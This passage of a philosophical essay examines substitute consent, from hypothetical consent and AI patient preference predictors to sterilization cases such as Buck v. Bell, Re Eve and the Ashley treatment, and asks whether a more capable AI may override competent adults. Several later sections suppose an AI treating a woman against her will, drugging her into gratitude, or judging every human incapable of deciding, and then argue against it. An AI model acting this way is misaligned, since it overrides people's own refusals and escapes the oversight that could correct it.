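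Enoch defends this kind of reasoning in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* by distinguishing two values that people call autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over your own life, and nonalienation is living in a way that fits your deepest commitments. Imagined consent can't give the stranger sovereignty, since she hasn't actually consented, but it can help doctors avoid treating her in a way that conflicts with those commitments. If her friends report that she is a Jehovah's Witness, nonalienation counts against the transfusion.

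Boonin considers whether the idea could justify spaying a cat. Tom Regan had already applied something like it to euthanasia. Regan assumes that a cat dying in agony from feline leukaemia has no idea what death is, and so has no desire to die, but she does want the pain to stop. If killing her is the only way to stop it, killing her respects a preference she actually has. A defender of what Boonin calls "preference-respecting spaying" could similarly argue that a cat who knew how many kittens already lack homes would choose the operation.

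Boonin replies that nobody knows what such a cat would choose. Few people doubt that a cat wants her own agony to end, but it is much less obvious that she would accept surgery to spare other animals. If caretakers may assume she cares that much about others, they can justify almost any harm to her that helps someone else.

The argument is stronger when sterilization benefits the cat herself, since a roaming female presumably does not want to be ill or exhausted by repeated litters. But when she is in heat, she also wants to reach the tom outside. To say which she would choose, someone has to decide how much foresight to imagine her having, and a cat able to weigh the risk of pyometra (a uterine infection) against mating would be little like a real cat.

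*What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Conitzer, takes this difficulty to an extreme. It presents short fictional memoirs of humans who try to do whatever ants would want. In one, a council that specializes in guessing ants' preferences has decided that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, because time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop quickly. The council was divided, but it had long since given up asking the ants. Conitzer doubts that there is an answer to whether ants would want this, because ants that could understand the offer would have to be different from actual ants. If the council stopped guessing and maximized the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for them.

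Refusing to guess what the weaker party would want can be just as bad. In another memoir, the humans may take only actions that ants would recognize. When a fungus strikes, they can steer infected ants away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. The ants would clearly have wanted the antifungal, since they already try to stay alive. Hypothetical consent is fairly safe when the caretaker finds a new way to satisfy a want that the weaker party already has, but much less safe when the caretaker has to supply the want as well.

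The gap between AI and people may never be as wide as the gap between people and ants. Conitzer considers that an AI might be smarter than everyone and still be able to explain its options to people, if both made enough effort, but he doesn't think anyone can be confident of that.

### Extrapolating the wishes of humanity

An early proposal for AI would apply hypothetical consent to all of humanity. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

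Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to everyone. An AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become the people they hope to be, and had developed together for longer. It would act on those predicted wishes where they agree. Agreement would depend on how strong and settled the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so the strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might block a weak and confused preference of 60%.

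Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a predicted wish to the real person. Fred would accept box B as soon as someone showed him the diamond, so that distance is short. At medium distance he would need a long education before he accepted the wish, and at long distance he would find it incomprehensible. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and someone wants to know how he would design an AI. He would have to study for years before he could answer, and his answer might depend on how those years went. The Fred of today might not recognize any of these later Freds as himself, which would put him in much the same position as Boonin's cat.

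Under the proposal, the AI should therefore be wary of acting on distant wishes, especially those that call for it to do something rather than refrain. Suppose people's remote future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. The AI shouldn't fill anyone's life with cheesecake because of this, but it might stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the predictions become too chaotic, a young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

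These limits are sensible for any caretaker, but Yudkowsky was not sure that all of them belonged in the first version of the AI. He worried that strict rules about how much agreement is needed would make a flawed first design too hard to replace. He also described the essay as already obsolete.

In Yudkowsky's view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his human friends should drop it, because people are poor at predicting what others would want and too eager to run their lives. A very capable AI might have neither fault. Yudkowsky thinks a genie would not be helping Fred if it tried to explain that his wish was dangerous, then granted it anyway when he told it to stop arguing. On this view, the seriously ill woman's doctors would have to respect her refusal, but an AI might not have to.

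### What this person would have chosen

Substituted judgment means deciding as a particular person would have decided. Unlike most appeals to hypothetical consent, it relies on what that person said and valued. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* explains that most people never write instructions for their future care, and that those who do often fail to foresee the situation that arises. A surrogate, usually a relative, then has to work out what the patient would have wanted. If a man has told his daughter many times that he would rather die than live on a ventilator, his stated wishes seem a better guide than a doctor's view of what is good for him. Substituted judgment cannot guide a decision to sterilize a dog, because the dog never had an opinion about sterility.

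Relatives are not very good at predicting which treatments a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a 2006 review of 16 studies. The studies asked patients whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in various imagined situations, and separately asked their surrogates to predict the answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those the law would have appointed, and several studies found that doctors did worse. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median accuracy of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%.

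Even these figures overstate how well relatives predict patients' choices, because many of the answers are easy to guess. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatment for an imagined stroke. In one scenario the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. Kappa, the usual statistic for agreement beyond chance, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It did not exceed 0.18 in any of the four scenarios.

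Evidence is mixed on whether talking beforehand helps surrogates predict a patient's wishes. The 2006 review found no improvement. Two older studies in the dementia review found that surrogates were more accurate after they had discussed the patient's wishes or heard the patient discuss them. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which the only clear effect of such talks was that surrogates were less likely to say they didn't know, so some may have become more confident without learning more about the patient's wishes.

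Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would not want it otherwise. In the scenarios where the rule could be compared with surrogates, it was right 78.5% of the time and they were right 78.4% of the time. Surrogates are usually right 68% of the time, and Shalowitz and colleagues suspect they did better here because many of these scenarios were easier than the rest.

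### Software that predicts what patients want

Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a proposal for a patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted to survey large numbers of people and use characteristics such as age, education and religion to estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a more personal version, a language model trained on material by or about the patient whose choices it predicts. They hope this would also relieve families, who often find these decisions very stressful.

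Nobody has tested their full design, but researchers have tested simpler ones. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used the answers of Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They built one model from demographic facts, another from the kind of data found in medical records, and a third from fuller information about participants' preferences. All three models predicted participants' choices more accurately than their partners did.

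Language models have done about as well on artificial patients. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023. They showed it 28 choices that each patient had made between cancer treatments and asked it to predict 20 more. The treatments differed in expected survival, side effects and cost. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, published by the same team in 2026, reports a second test, in which GPT-4 predicted how kidney patients would choose between two organs.

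| Who or what predicted | Whose choices | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates, in 16 studies | 2,595 patients, mostly on life-saving treatment | 68% |
| Models by Starke and colleagues | 1,811 Swiss adults, on resuscitation | Up to 70.6% |
| GPT-4, shown 28 earlier choices | 50 synthetic cancer patients | 70.5% |
| GPT-4, shown one earlier choice | 605 synthetic kidney patients | 75.5% |
| GPT-4, shown five earlier choices | The same 605 | 80.0% |

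The choices differ in difficulty, so the rows don't show which predictor is best. The synthetic patients may also make the task easier. The researchers generated them by computer from real patients' answers, and simulated choices may be more regular than those of someone who is frightened and in pain. In the kidney test, GPT-4 was already right three-quarters of the time with a single choice to work from, so much of its success may have come from predicting what most people prefer. Newer models might do considerably better. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which a model given interviews predicted people's attitudes with about 85% accuracy, which they compare with how consistently people repeat their own answers after two weeks.

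Hospitals do not use any of these systems yet. *Patient preference predictors revisited* attributes this to a design that predicts a few general preferences but leaves out the setting, timing and family relationships that shape a real decision.

A more basic problem is that nobody can check the predictions that matter, because a patient who dies can't confirm that the decision was right. Researchers instead ask people who can still decide for themselves about imagined situations and test their systems on the answers, but those answers can change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports a review in which about 30% of patients changed their wishes about end-of-life care unpredictably. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make care decisions for them by working through five scenarios, and nine revised at least one preference in the process.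 One participant said that "minute nuances" in the scenarios could shift the choice. If people form their wishes partly by working through a decision, there may be no settled wish for a model to find beforehand.

A correct prediction can also have the wrong basis. Shalowitz and colleagues imagine a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If 90% of similar men would refuse antibiotics, a population-based predictor would predict that he would too. He may be one of the other 10%. Even if he isn't, his doctors would be withholding treatment because of what other men think. The personalized version avoids that objection, but *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that it has no useful role. If the patient's messages contain evidence of what he wanted, his family can read them, and if the messages contain no such evidence, the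 model has no personal information to use. This argument underrates how hard it is to find three relevant messages among fifty thousand, but a model could find them and show them to the family without predicting what he would have decided.

### What resistance shows

Animals and small children cannot consent, but they can cooperate or resist, and research ethics already gives this some weight. American rules on research with children generally require researchers to seek the child's assent as well as a parent's permission, and a child who merely fails to object has not assented. Parents can overrule a refusal if the study offers a sick child an important benefit unavailable elsewhere.

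Pepper and Healey think animals cannot consent, even with perfect information, because consent involves intentions about rights and duties that animals cannot form. An animal can still assent to an activity by willingly taking part in it, or dissent by refusing. Their example is Esther, a pig who lives in a house. She understands the choice of whether to let someone stroke her as well as anyone does, and she has a real interest in making it. Pepper and Healey argue that this understanding and interest together give her a right to decide, so people should leave her alone if she walks away, even if grooming would do her good.

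Pepper and Healey's account is the best case for relying on behaviour, but it also shows where the method fails. They judge competence decision by decision, so a patient may be able to decide about a mild sedative but not about a complicated course of treatment. Similarly, a dog that struggles on the vet's table is competent to object to being handled, but we can't learn anything about sterilization from its behaviour, because it doesn't know what the visit is for. It would struggle in the same way over a rabies shot. Another dog may trot in wagging its tail and fall asleep without a struggle, but it doesn't know either, so it has not agreed to be sterile.

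The dog's struggling still gives its owner a reason to act differently, such as by asking for a sedative before the journey or finding a gentler vet. Training might even teach the dog to hold still for an injection, but it would then be assenting to the injection, not to the sterilization. Similarly, a delirious patient who pulls at his breathing tube is showing the nurses that the tube hurts, and they would be rash to conclude that he wants to die.

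A caretaker can also produce assent. In their later paper, *Pets, Power and Legitimacy*, Healey and Pepper (2025) point out that owners train their pets to tolerate being held and bathed, and that pets rarely choose to live with people at all. They conclude that the whole institution of pet keeping is illegitimate. Someone who rejects that conclusion can still accept that an owner who cites an animal's calm as permission may have spent years training it to be calm. An AI that took people's habit of following its suggestions as agreement to whatever it did next might likewise have created that habit itself.

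### Being glad afterwards

The last substitute is later endorsement, which justifies an intervention by the gratitude that follows it. A child who screamed at the dentist may be grateful at twenty to have all their teeth. Yudkowsky uses predicted regret in a similar way. In his example, Fred will be disappointed if he opens box A and satisfied if he opens box B, which is one reason to think he really wants box B.

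Fred's reaction is informative because it depends on which box he gets. In other cases the person would be content either way.

| Intervention | Reaction if it happens | Reaction if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Giving Fred box B instead of box A | Satisfied | Disappointed |
| Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist | Glad | Glad to have been left alone |
| Neutering a well-kept male dog | Content | Content |

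In an example by Carroll and colleagues, an AI converts Bob, who is sincerely grateful afterwards, but the AI could have predicted his gratitude whatever it had converted him to. The dog feels no gratitude, and its contentment, like Bess's, is not a judgment of the operation.

It is also not enough that the woman would react better to being treated than to being left alone. Suppose the AI treats her against her will and adds a drug that makes her grateful for it. She will be glad if treated, and ill and frightened if left alone. The comparison favours treatment, but the drug would have made her equally grateful for the loss of a leg. Her gladness counts only if it comes from something she already cared about, such as seeing her grandson start school.

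Sometimes those being cared for have reason to be grateful, even though their caretaker doesn't deserve it. In another of Conitzer's memoirs, humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten the ants, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and drop them beside the colonies to spear them. A rescued ant would have good reason to be thankful for the spear, but the ants would have been better off without humans.

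An intervention can change the person who later judges it, even without manipulating her. Earp and colleagues note that a patient who recovers may not say what she would have said before losing capacity, because illness and treatment can transform people. A defender of intervention could answer that the patient's later opinion should count for more, because her later self has to live the life. That opinion should count for something, but patients killed by forced treatment cannot object, so a doctor who listens only to survivors will overestimate how many patients approve. The caretaker also has to act before the patient can be grateful, relying on a prediction that she will be. Like any other form of hypothetical consent, that prediction is not an act of the patient's.

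As a partial remedy, Yudkowsky suggests counting only those changes in a person that the person would want counted. Someone might accept the judgment of a better-informed version of themselves, for example, but not that of a drugged one. The safest way to find out which later selves a person trusts is to ask them, but an AI that can do that can also ask them about the treatment.

### When the person can be asked

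Hypothetical consent and substituted judgment are evidence about what someone wants. Even a correct prediction that someone would consent is not itself consent, just as an opinion poll that correctly predicts an election does not decide who wins. While a patient is unconscious, a prediction that she would accept treatment might be the best guide her doctors have. If she wakes up and refuses, they can no longer rely on it.

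The woman's refusal differs from Fred's request for the wrong box, though someone who wants the AI to act on the prediction could say she is making the same mistake. Fred's friends could open the boxes and let him look, whereas the woman already knows what the treatment does and roughly how long she would live with it, and she still says no. If a very accurate model predicts that she would say yes, either it is wrong about her or its prediction fits a slightly different woman, perhaps one who was less afraid of the side effects. That would be a good reason for the AI to ask whether something could be done about the side effects, but the other woman's yes would not count as her consent.

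*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* likewise holds that clinical AI may suggest what a patient's priorities might be or prompt a useful question, but must not replace the patient's own account when the patient can take part. The paper cites a 2025 review which found that preference prediction often served clinicians or the running of the service, while few studies helped patients understand their own preferences.

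Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that would make better use of the technology. While a person is still well, a model could draft instructions for her future care from what it knows about her. She would read the draft, question it, perhaps show it to her family, and correct any mistakes. Once she approved it, the doctors would have her own decision to follow, even if the model had written most of the text.

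## People sterilized on the decision of guardians, courts and states

Hypothetical consent and substituted judgment at least refer to what a person might want. During the twentieth century, many governments sterilized people without consent or any substitute for it, because officials thought society would benefit. Courts have since required that sterilization benefit the person herself, but judges in Canada and England disagreed about whether it ever could.

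### Carrie Buck

In 1924 Virginia passed a law that let its mental institutions sterilize inmates whom officials considered unfit to have children. Officials chose Carrie Buck, a young unmarried mother, as the test case. They said that she, her mother and her baby daughter were all "feeble-minded", which was supposed to show that the condition ran in the family. The US Supreme Court approved the operation in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough" and that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes".

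Holmes also saw an advantage for the inmates, because a sterilized woman could leave the institution and free her place for someone else. But the state had confined her and made the operation a condition of her release, much as a family might take in a stray cat only if they can spay her.

The facts were also wrong. Bates reports in *Sterilising the Apparently Incapable, Further Thoughts and Developments* that teachers thought Buck's daughter very intelligent. The director of a Virginia hospital later judged that neither Buck nor her younger sister, whom the state also sterilized, was intellectually disabled by modern standards. Virginia sterilized some 8,300 people in its institutions between 1924 and 1972, and American states sterilized more than 70,000 under such laws.

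Accurate facts would have saved Buck, but the court would still have allowed the sterilization of a woman who really did have a hereditary disability. Holmes considered what such a woman's children might cost the public but gave no weight to whether she wanted any, showing a contempt that a better intelligence test would not have corrected.

Buck's appeal reached the U.S. Supreme Court, but her lawyer, Irving Whitehead, had sat on the institution's board, and he called no witnesses for her. In 1942, in *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, the Court described having children as a basic right, but it did not overrule *Buck v. Bell*. As late as 1976, North Carolina's highest court upheld a law that allowed the state to sterilize people with intellectual disabilities. The young man in that case was not sterilized, apparently because he matured during the case and his mother no longer thought the operation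 was necessary.

### India's Emergency

In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency that lasted 21 months. Her government jailed opponents and censored the press. It also greatly expanded a sterilization programme, arguing that population growth was keeping the country poor. The Shah Commission, the official inquiry that followed, counted 2.6 million sterilizations in 1975–76 and 8.1 million in 1976–77, nearly twice that year's target of 4.3 million. Most of the operations in 1976–77 were vasectomies. The commission also recorded 1,774 deaths connected with the operations and 548 complaints that officials had sterilized unmarried people.

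Nobody knows how many of these people were willing. Some accepted a payment, and others gave in because they would otherwise have lost wages, a licence or a place to live. The central government gave each state a target, the states divided it among districts, and local officials told teachers and other public employees how many people to bring in. An elderly or unmarried man counted toward the quota as much as a father of five, so the number of operations became a poor guide to the number of births prevented. Peru later made a similar mistake. *Sex and the Sacred* (Savell, 2004) cites reports that the Peruvian government sterilized more than 250,000 poor women between 1995 and 1998 to reduce poverty, and that regional quotas led officials to use threats, bribes and fraud.

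Indians had little chance to object while the Emergency lasted. In April 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that people the government had detained could not challenge their detention in court. The first effective opportunity to object was the election of March 1977, when voters removed Gandhi from office. Her party did worst in the northern states where the sterilization campaign had been harshest. Sterilizations fell to under a million the following year. Indian women had about five children on average then and have about two now, without another campaign of that kind. The decline was not purely voluntary, because India went on paying people to accept sterilization, but it suggests that the government was wrong to think it needed so much force.

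### One standard and two answers

When a court decides for a person who cannot decide for herself, it usually applies the best interests standard, which requires a guardian or judge to choose what is best for her, whatever she would have chosen. Benefits to her family or to taxpayers do not count. The standard rules out the arguments that governments made in Virginia and India, but it leaves the judge to decide what is good for her.

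The Supreme Court of Canada's *E. (Mrs.) v. Eve* (1986), usually known as *Re Eve*, concerned a 24-year-old woman with a mild to moderate intellectual disability. She also had extreme expressive aphasia, an inability to put her thoughts into words, so even a psychiatrist could not tell how much she understood. At a school for disabled adults she became close to a male student, and they talked of marriage until the school put a stop to it. Her mother, a widow approaching sixty, feared that Eve would become pregnant and that she would have to raise the child herself, so she asked for permission to have Eve's fallopian tubes tied. The first judge refused. An appeal court allowed sterilization and approved a hysterectomy, a much bigger operation than the one her mother had requested.

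The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Gérard La Forest found the supposed benefits to Eve weak. Nobody had shown that giving birth was more traumatic for women with intellectual disabilities than for others. Studies had found that parents with such disabilities were as fond of their children as other parents, and La Forest saw any difficulty they had affording children as a social problem. He considered removing Eve's uterus to spare her from managing her periods clearly excessive. He sympathized with her mother, but said the court could not use its power for the mother's benefit.

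The damage from the operation, by contrast, was certain, and no later court could undo it. La Forest also cited research in which sterilized people with intellectual disabilities tended to see the operation as a mark of lower status. Dogs do not see neutering this way. He concluded that courts should never authorize non-therapeutic sterilization (sterilization not needed to treat a serious illness) for someone who had not consented, because they could never safely decide that it was good for that person.

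Six months later, in *Re B* (1987), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed the sterilization of a 17-year-old who had epilepsy and the understanding of a child of five or six. She had normal sexual interest but did not connect sex with pregnancy. The local council that looked after her applied for the operation and her mother supported it, while the Official Solicitor, who represented her, opposed it. Experts thought pregnancy would be disastrous. She would not understand labour, and a caesarean would be dangerous because she tore open her scars. The main alternative was a daily pill, which had only a 40% chance of being compatible with her other medicines and which she might refuse when she was upset.

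The Lords disagreed with *Re Eve*. Lord Hailsham found La Forest's conclusion "totally unconvincing", and said that to speak of a right to reproduce for someone who could not understand pregnancy or care for a child was "wholly to part company with reality". Lord Bridge thought that arguing over whether an operation was therapeutic distracted judges from asking whether it was good for the patient. Lord Oliver objected that La Forest's rule might forbid a court to protect someone from future harm, which was the purpose of its power.

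Bates points out that B was considerably more disabled than Eve, so judges who agreed about everything else might still have treated the two women differently. But the courts also disagreed about the rule. The Lords' criticism is fair if B's case was as her doctors described it, because a flat ban would have denied her an operation that was good for her. La Forest would reply that judges cannot reliably identify such cases, and that a refusal, unlike a sterilization, leaves other options open. This argument is weakened by the fact that a pregnancy nobody notices in time is also irreversible. It is strongest when contraception or supervision can keep the woman safe while everyone waits.

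The court could authorize B's sterilization only until she turned 18, so the judges had to act on what they knew when she was 17. They also relied heavily on doctors. *Law and Rhetoric* criticizes the Lords' two sterilization rulings of the late 1980s for letting medical opinion settle the matter while hardly mentioning what the women wanted or the poor care that exposed them to abuse. English judges later became more careful. In *SL v SL* (2000), the Court of Appeal overturned permission to sterilize a woman with a severe learning disability, preferring to try a hormone-releasing coil first.

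Savell suggests that the two countries differed because judges in one worried about disabled people's sexuality and saw sterilization as a humane solution, while judges in the other worried about equality before the law and saw it as a violation. If she is right, more medical evidence would not have led them to agree.

### When families decide without a court

Many of these decisions never reach a judge. In Marion's Case (*Secretary, Department of Health and Community Services*, 1992), Australia's High Court held that parents generally need a court's permission to sterilize a disabled child. Savell reports that the government later admitted to about 200 illegal sterilizations in the five years after the ruling. A former disability commissioner had counted 1,045 operations on disabled girls in that period, but the health minister described most of them as routine gynaecology.

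Savell also describes a Canadian case in which the reasons for castration resembled those usually given for castrating a dog. In 2002 officials in British Columbia discovered that a 25-year-old man with a learning disability, known as A.R., had been surgically castrated without his consent. His mother had feared that his sexual urges and violent outbursts would lead to permanent confinement. The officials sued her, the hospital and the health professionals. One newspaper pointed out that she was a single mother of five with little money, and that a richer family might have found enough help to avoid the operation. Her reason was real, just as an aggressive dog really may lose its home, but it depended on how little support she had been offered.

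### The Ashley case

Ashley, a girl in Seattle, could not sit up, walk or speak at the age of six, and her doctors did not expect her mind to develop beyond that of an infant. She smiled and made sounds when people were affectionate to her. In 2004 surgeons removed her uterus and breast buds, and she then took high doses of oestrogen, which stops growth early by closing the growth plates in the bones. Gunther and Diekema described the case in *Attenuating Growth in Children With Profound Developmental Disability* (2006) and recommended the treatment for similar children whose parents asked for it. They estimated that a five-year-old boy might end up as much as 60 cm shorter and over 45 kg lighter than he would without it.

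Her parents said they were acting for Ashley's comfort, not their own convenience. If she stayed small, they could move her more easily, take her on outings and keep her at home. She would also avoid periods, the discomfort of large breasts, and pregnancy if someone abused her. The last reason is weak, because a hysterectomy does not prevent abuse and rules out a pregnancy that might reveal it.

The hospital's ethics committee met the family and agreed that the long-term benefits to Ashley outweighed the risks. Gunther and Diekema reasoned that height helps people find work or a partner, and that Ashley would lose nothing by staying small because she would never look for either. They also reasoned that a child who is easy to lift would be moved more often, which would lower her risk of medical complications. They saw no conflict between her interests and her parents', although her parents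 would also benefit greatly from being able to lift her.

Disability-rights advocates rejected the idea that this was a private family matter. In *Devaluing People with Disabilities*, Carlson, Smith and Wilker (2012) argue that the right to an intact body belongs to the child, not her family. They quote Anne McDonald, who was the size of a four-year-old at 18 and wrote that people had treated her like a small child because of it. She thought Ashley probably understood what had happened to her. Critics have questioned how much of McDonald's published writing was her own, because she spelled out words while a helper supported her arm. People may badly underestimate someone who cannot speak, as they did McDonald for years if the critics were wrong, or they may attribute other people's words to her, as happened if the critics were right.

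The philosophical paper *Disability* defends Ashley's treatment on the view that a disability is whatever makes a person's life go worse in her circumstances. If growing to full size would have made Ashley's life worse, stopping her growth helped her, even though it made her less like other people. In the paper, this conclusion depends on the benefits being real. It also depends on which circumstances people treat as fixed, since a hoist and paid helpers might have provided some of the same benefits without surgery.

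The ethics committee told Ashley's parents to get a "court review" of the hysterectomy. Their lawyer wrote to them that they did not need a court order, because sterilization was not the only purpose of the operation. The surgeon mistook this letter for the court review, checked with the hospital's medical director and went ahead. The Washington Protection & Advocacy System's *Investigative Report Regarding the "Ashley Treatment"* (2007) found that performing the hysterectomy without a court order broke state law. Washington's courts required a hearing in which someone independent argued for the child. Whoever wanted the operation had to prove, among other things, that she was likely to have sex that could lead to pregnancy, that every less drastic method of contraception was unsuitable, and that no better method was about to become available. It would have been very hard to prove all this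 about a six-year-old.

The investigators also cited a case in which a court had appointed a guardian for a girl called K.M. The guardian agreed to her sterilization without questioning her parents or doctors, and an appeal court called the appointment a "meaningless gesture". In Ashley's case, nobody outside her family and hospital spoke for her. The hospital promised to require court orders and to put a disability-rights advocate on its ethics committee.

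*Navigating Growth Attenuation in Children with Profound Disabilities* (2010) describes the deliberations of a twenty-person working group that could not agree on the ethics, although most members accepted a compromise. By 2012 Ashley's parents believed that at least a hundred other children had had the treatment. Doctors are still discussing it, and *A new prospective for the growth suppression in children* (Alotaibi, Ghandora and Alsomali, 2025) reports a case from Saudi Arabia.

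### Will and preferences

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, challenges the best interests standard itself. Under Article 12, disabled people have the same legal capacity as everyone else, and any arrangement for helping them exercise it must respect their "rights, will and preferences". Under Article 23, they keep their fertility on an equal basis with others. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interprets Article 12 as requiring countries to stop making decisions for disabled adults and to help them make their own. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, those around her must act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not on their view of her interests.

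In Eve's case, the judges discussed her future pregnancies at length, but the clearest evidence of her own wishes was that she had been close to a man and talked of marrying him. Someone applying Article 12 would have started with that evidence and might have found out how to help her have a relationship safely. It would still have been hard to learn whether she wanted a baby, since she could not express her thoughts.

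Critics object that some people's will cannot be known, because they are unconscious or have never been able to form a view on the question. Ashley liked company and affection, but she had no opinion about her height. Her parents could argue that keeping her small respected her wish for company, and their opponents could reply that she would have had company anyway. Interpreting a person's will from so little evidence is close to substituted judgment, which La Forest dismissed as a fiction when courts use it for someone who has never been able to choose. The Committee's approach still has the advantage of requiring caretakers to look for signs of what a person wants before they consult their own ideas about what is good for her.

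Countries still differ on this question. The Committee still tells governments to abolish guardianship, as it told North Korea in 2025 (compiled by the International Disability Alliance, 2025). England keeps the best interests standard but requires anyone applying it to consider the person's wishes. Colorado has repealed a law that permitted the forced sterilization of disabled people (Azher, *Changing Laws Can Change Lives*). In September 2026 the Delhi High Court considered a request for a hysterectomy on a woman with a mental disability. The judge said that disability can never be the sole reason for denying a woman reproductive autonomy (Thapliyal, 2026, *Disability Alone No Ground To Deny Reproductive Autonomy*).

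Sterilization for the public good has not disappeared either. In July 2026 a bill before Bolivia's legislature proposed sterilizing homeless women who use drugs. Its sponsors present it as rehabilitation. Its opponents reply in IDPC's *Civil society statement opposing the regressive bill proposing mandatory sterilisation* (2026) that Bolivia has no evidence-based treatment for drug dependence. If so, the state would be imposing a permanent operation on these women before offering them such treatment.

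### What a kinder and better-informed AI might still get wrong

An AI that knew the facts and cared about Carrie Buck would not have sterilized her, because it would have known that she was not disabled and given weight to her wish for children. La Forest admitted that judges know little about mental illness or contraception, and an AI could know a great deal about both. It would not have mistaken a lawyer's letter for a court order, and it might have found a contraceptive that suited B or persuaded India's planners that fertility would fall without force.

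The Canadian and English judges disagreed about how much an intact body matters to someone who may not understand its loss, and about how much risk of an irreversible mistake a court should accept. More knowledge would not have settled the dispute, and an AI would have to take a position on both questions. Its position might be sensible, but it would be a value judgment rather than a fact about the patient. An AI that expected medicine to advance quickly would have another reason to avoid permanent operations, since a better treatment might arrive within years.

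Ashley's parents loved her, and her doctors seem to have acted in good faith, but no independent person tested their reasoning. An AI's reasoning could go untested more easily, because people who found the AI kind and usually right would have little reason to appoint anyone to argue against it. If the AI supplied the opposing advocate itself, perhaps by running another copy of the same model, that copy might share its assumptions and be no more useful than K.M.'s guardian. An AI that advised every hospital could also repeat an error as widely as India's government did, while a mistaken parent or judge affects one person at a time.

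Courts apply the best interests standard only to people who cannot decide for themselves, so it should not override a seriously ill woman's refusal of treatment. That protection depends on who judges whether she can decide. Virginia's officials did not have to argue with Carrie Buck about whether she wanted children, because they had already classified her as feeble-minded. An AI that measured competence against its own abilities could classify every human being as unable to decide.

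## Whether knowing better gives a right to decide

A defender of such an AI could say that it would only be treating adults as adults already treat dogs and small children:

1. People may override a dog or a toddler for its own good because they understand its interests much better than it does.
2. A sufficiently capable AI would understand an adult's interests much better than the adult does.
3. So the AI may override the adult for the adult's own good.

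The second premise could be false, since the AI might be wrong about what matters to someone or might secretly serve the company that owns it. To give the argument its full strength, suppose that neither is the case and that, year after year, the AI predicts how people's choices will turn out, including how they will feel about them, far better than they can. The first premise also seems true. A father who takes a battery out of his daughter's mouth does not test her reasoning first. He knows what the battery would do to her and she doesn't, and that seems to be his whole justification. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find something else that justifies him.

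The conclusion may sound sinister only because it is unfamiliar. Schrag's *The Child in the Moral Order* describes a society called the Namuh, which has two classes. The Tluda are strong, intelligent and knowledgeable. Most of the Dlihc are weak and ignorant, and they live in Tluda households, which protect and feed them. This sounds like a caste system, but the names are "human", "adult" and "child" spelled backwards. A defender of AI rule could say that people would get used to being Dlihc. But children grow up, and parents are supposed to prepare them to take over their own lives. No adult will grow up to be an AI, so AI rule over adults would have no natural end, like human rule over dogs.

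### Relative competence and threshold competence

The philosopher Daniel Wikler tested the first premise in *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded* (1979), whose title uses the term then current for people with mild intellectual disabilities. The law often stops such people from signing contracts or refusing treatment on their own. Wikler asked what entitles people of average intelligence to impose these limits. If their greater intelligence does, then it also entitles highly gifted people to impose similar limits on people of average intelligence.

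On this relative view of competence, an AI may overrule gifted people, and a newer AI may overrule the first. The right to run people's lives would pass to a new AI with every major release. Someone who cares only about results could accept that. But people of average intelligence who restrict others on this ground would have to accept being restricted themselves, and few of them would.

Wikler's alternative is that competence is a threshold. A person who can do a task well enough is competent to do it, even if others can do it better. If a woman understands a contract well enough to sign it, a lawyer who understands it better can advise her but has no right to sign for her. This explains how average people could have a right to protect someone who cannot manage a contract, although gifted people have no such right over average people.

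In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) reaches a similar position. He thinks interference is sometimes permissible when the person both falls below some level of competence and would otherwise make a sufficiently serious mistake. He denies that an agent may interfere with someone "quite competent" merely because the agent is even more competent. If he is right, the first premise is incomplete. The father may take the battery because he knows better and because his daughter cannot yet make that decision adequately. A dog is not competent enough to make any decision about sterilization, but most adults are competent enough to make most decisions about their own lives, however much more competent an AI may be.

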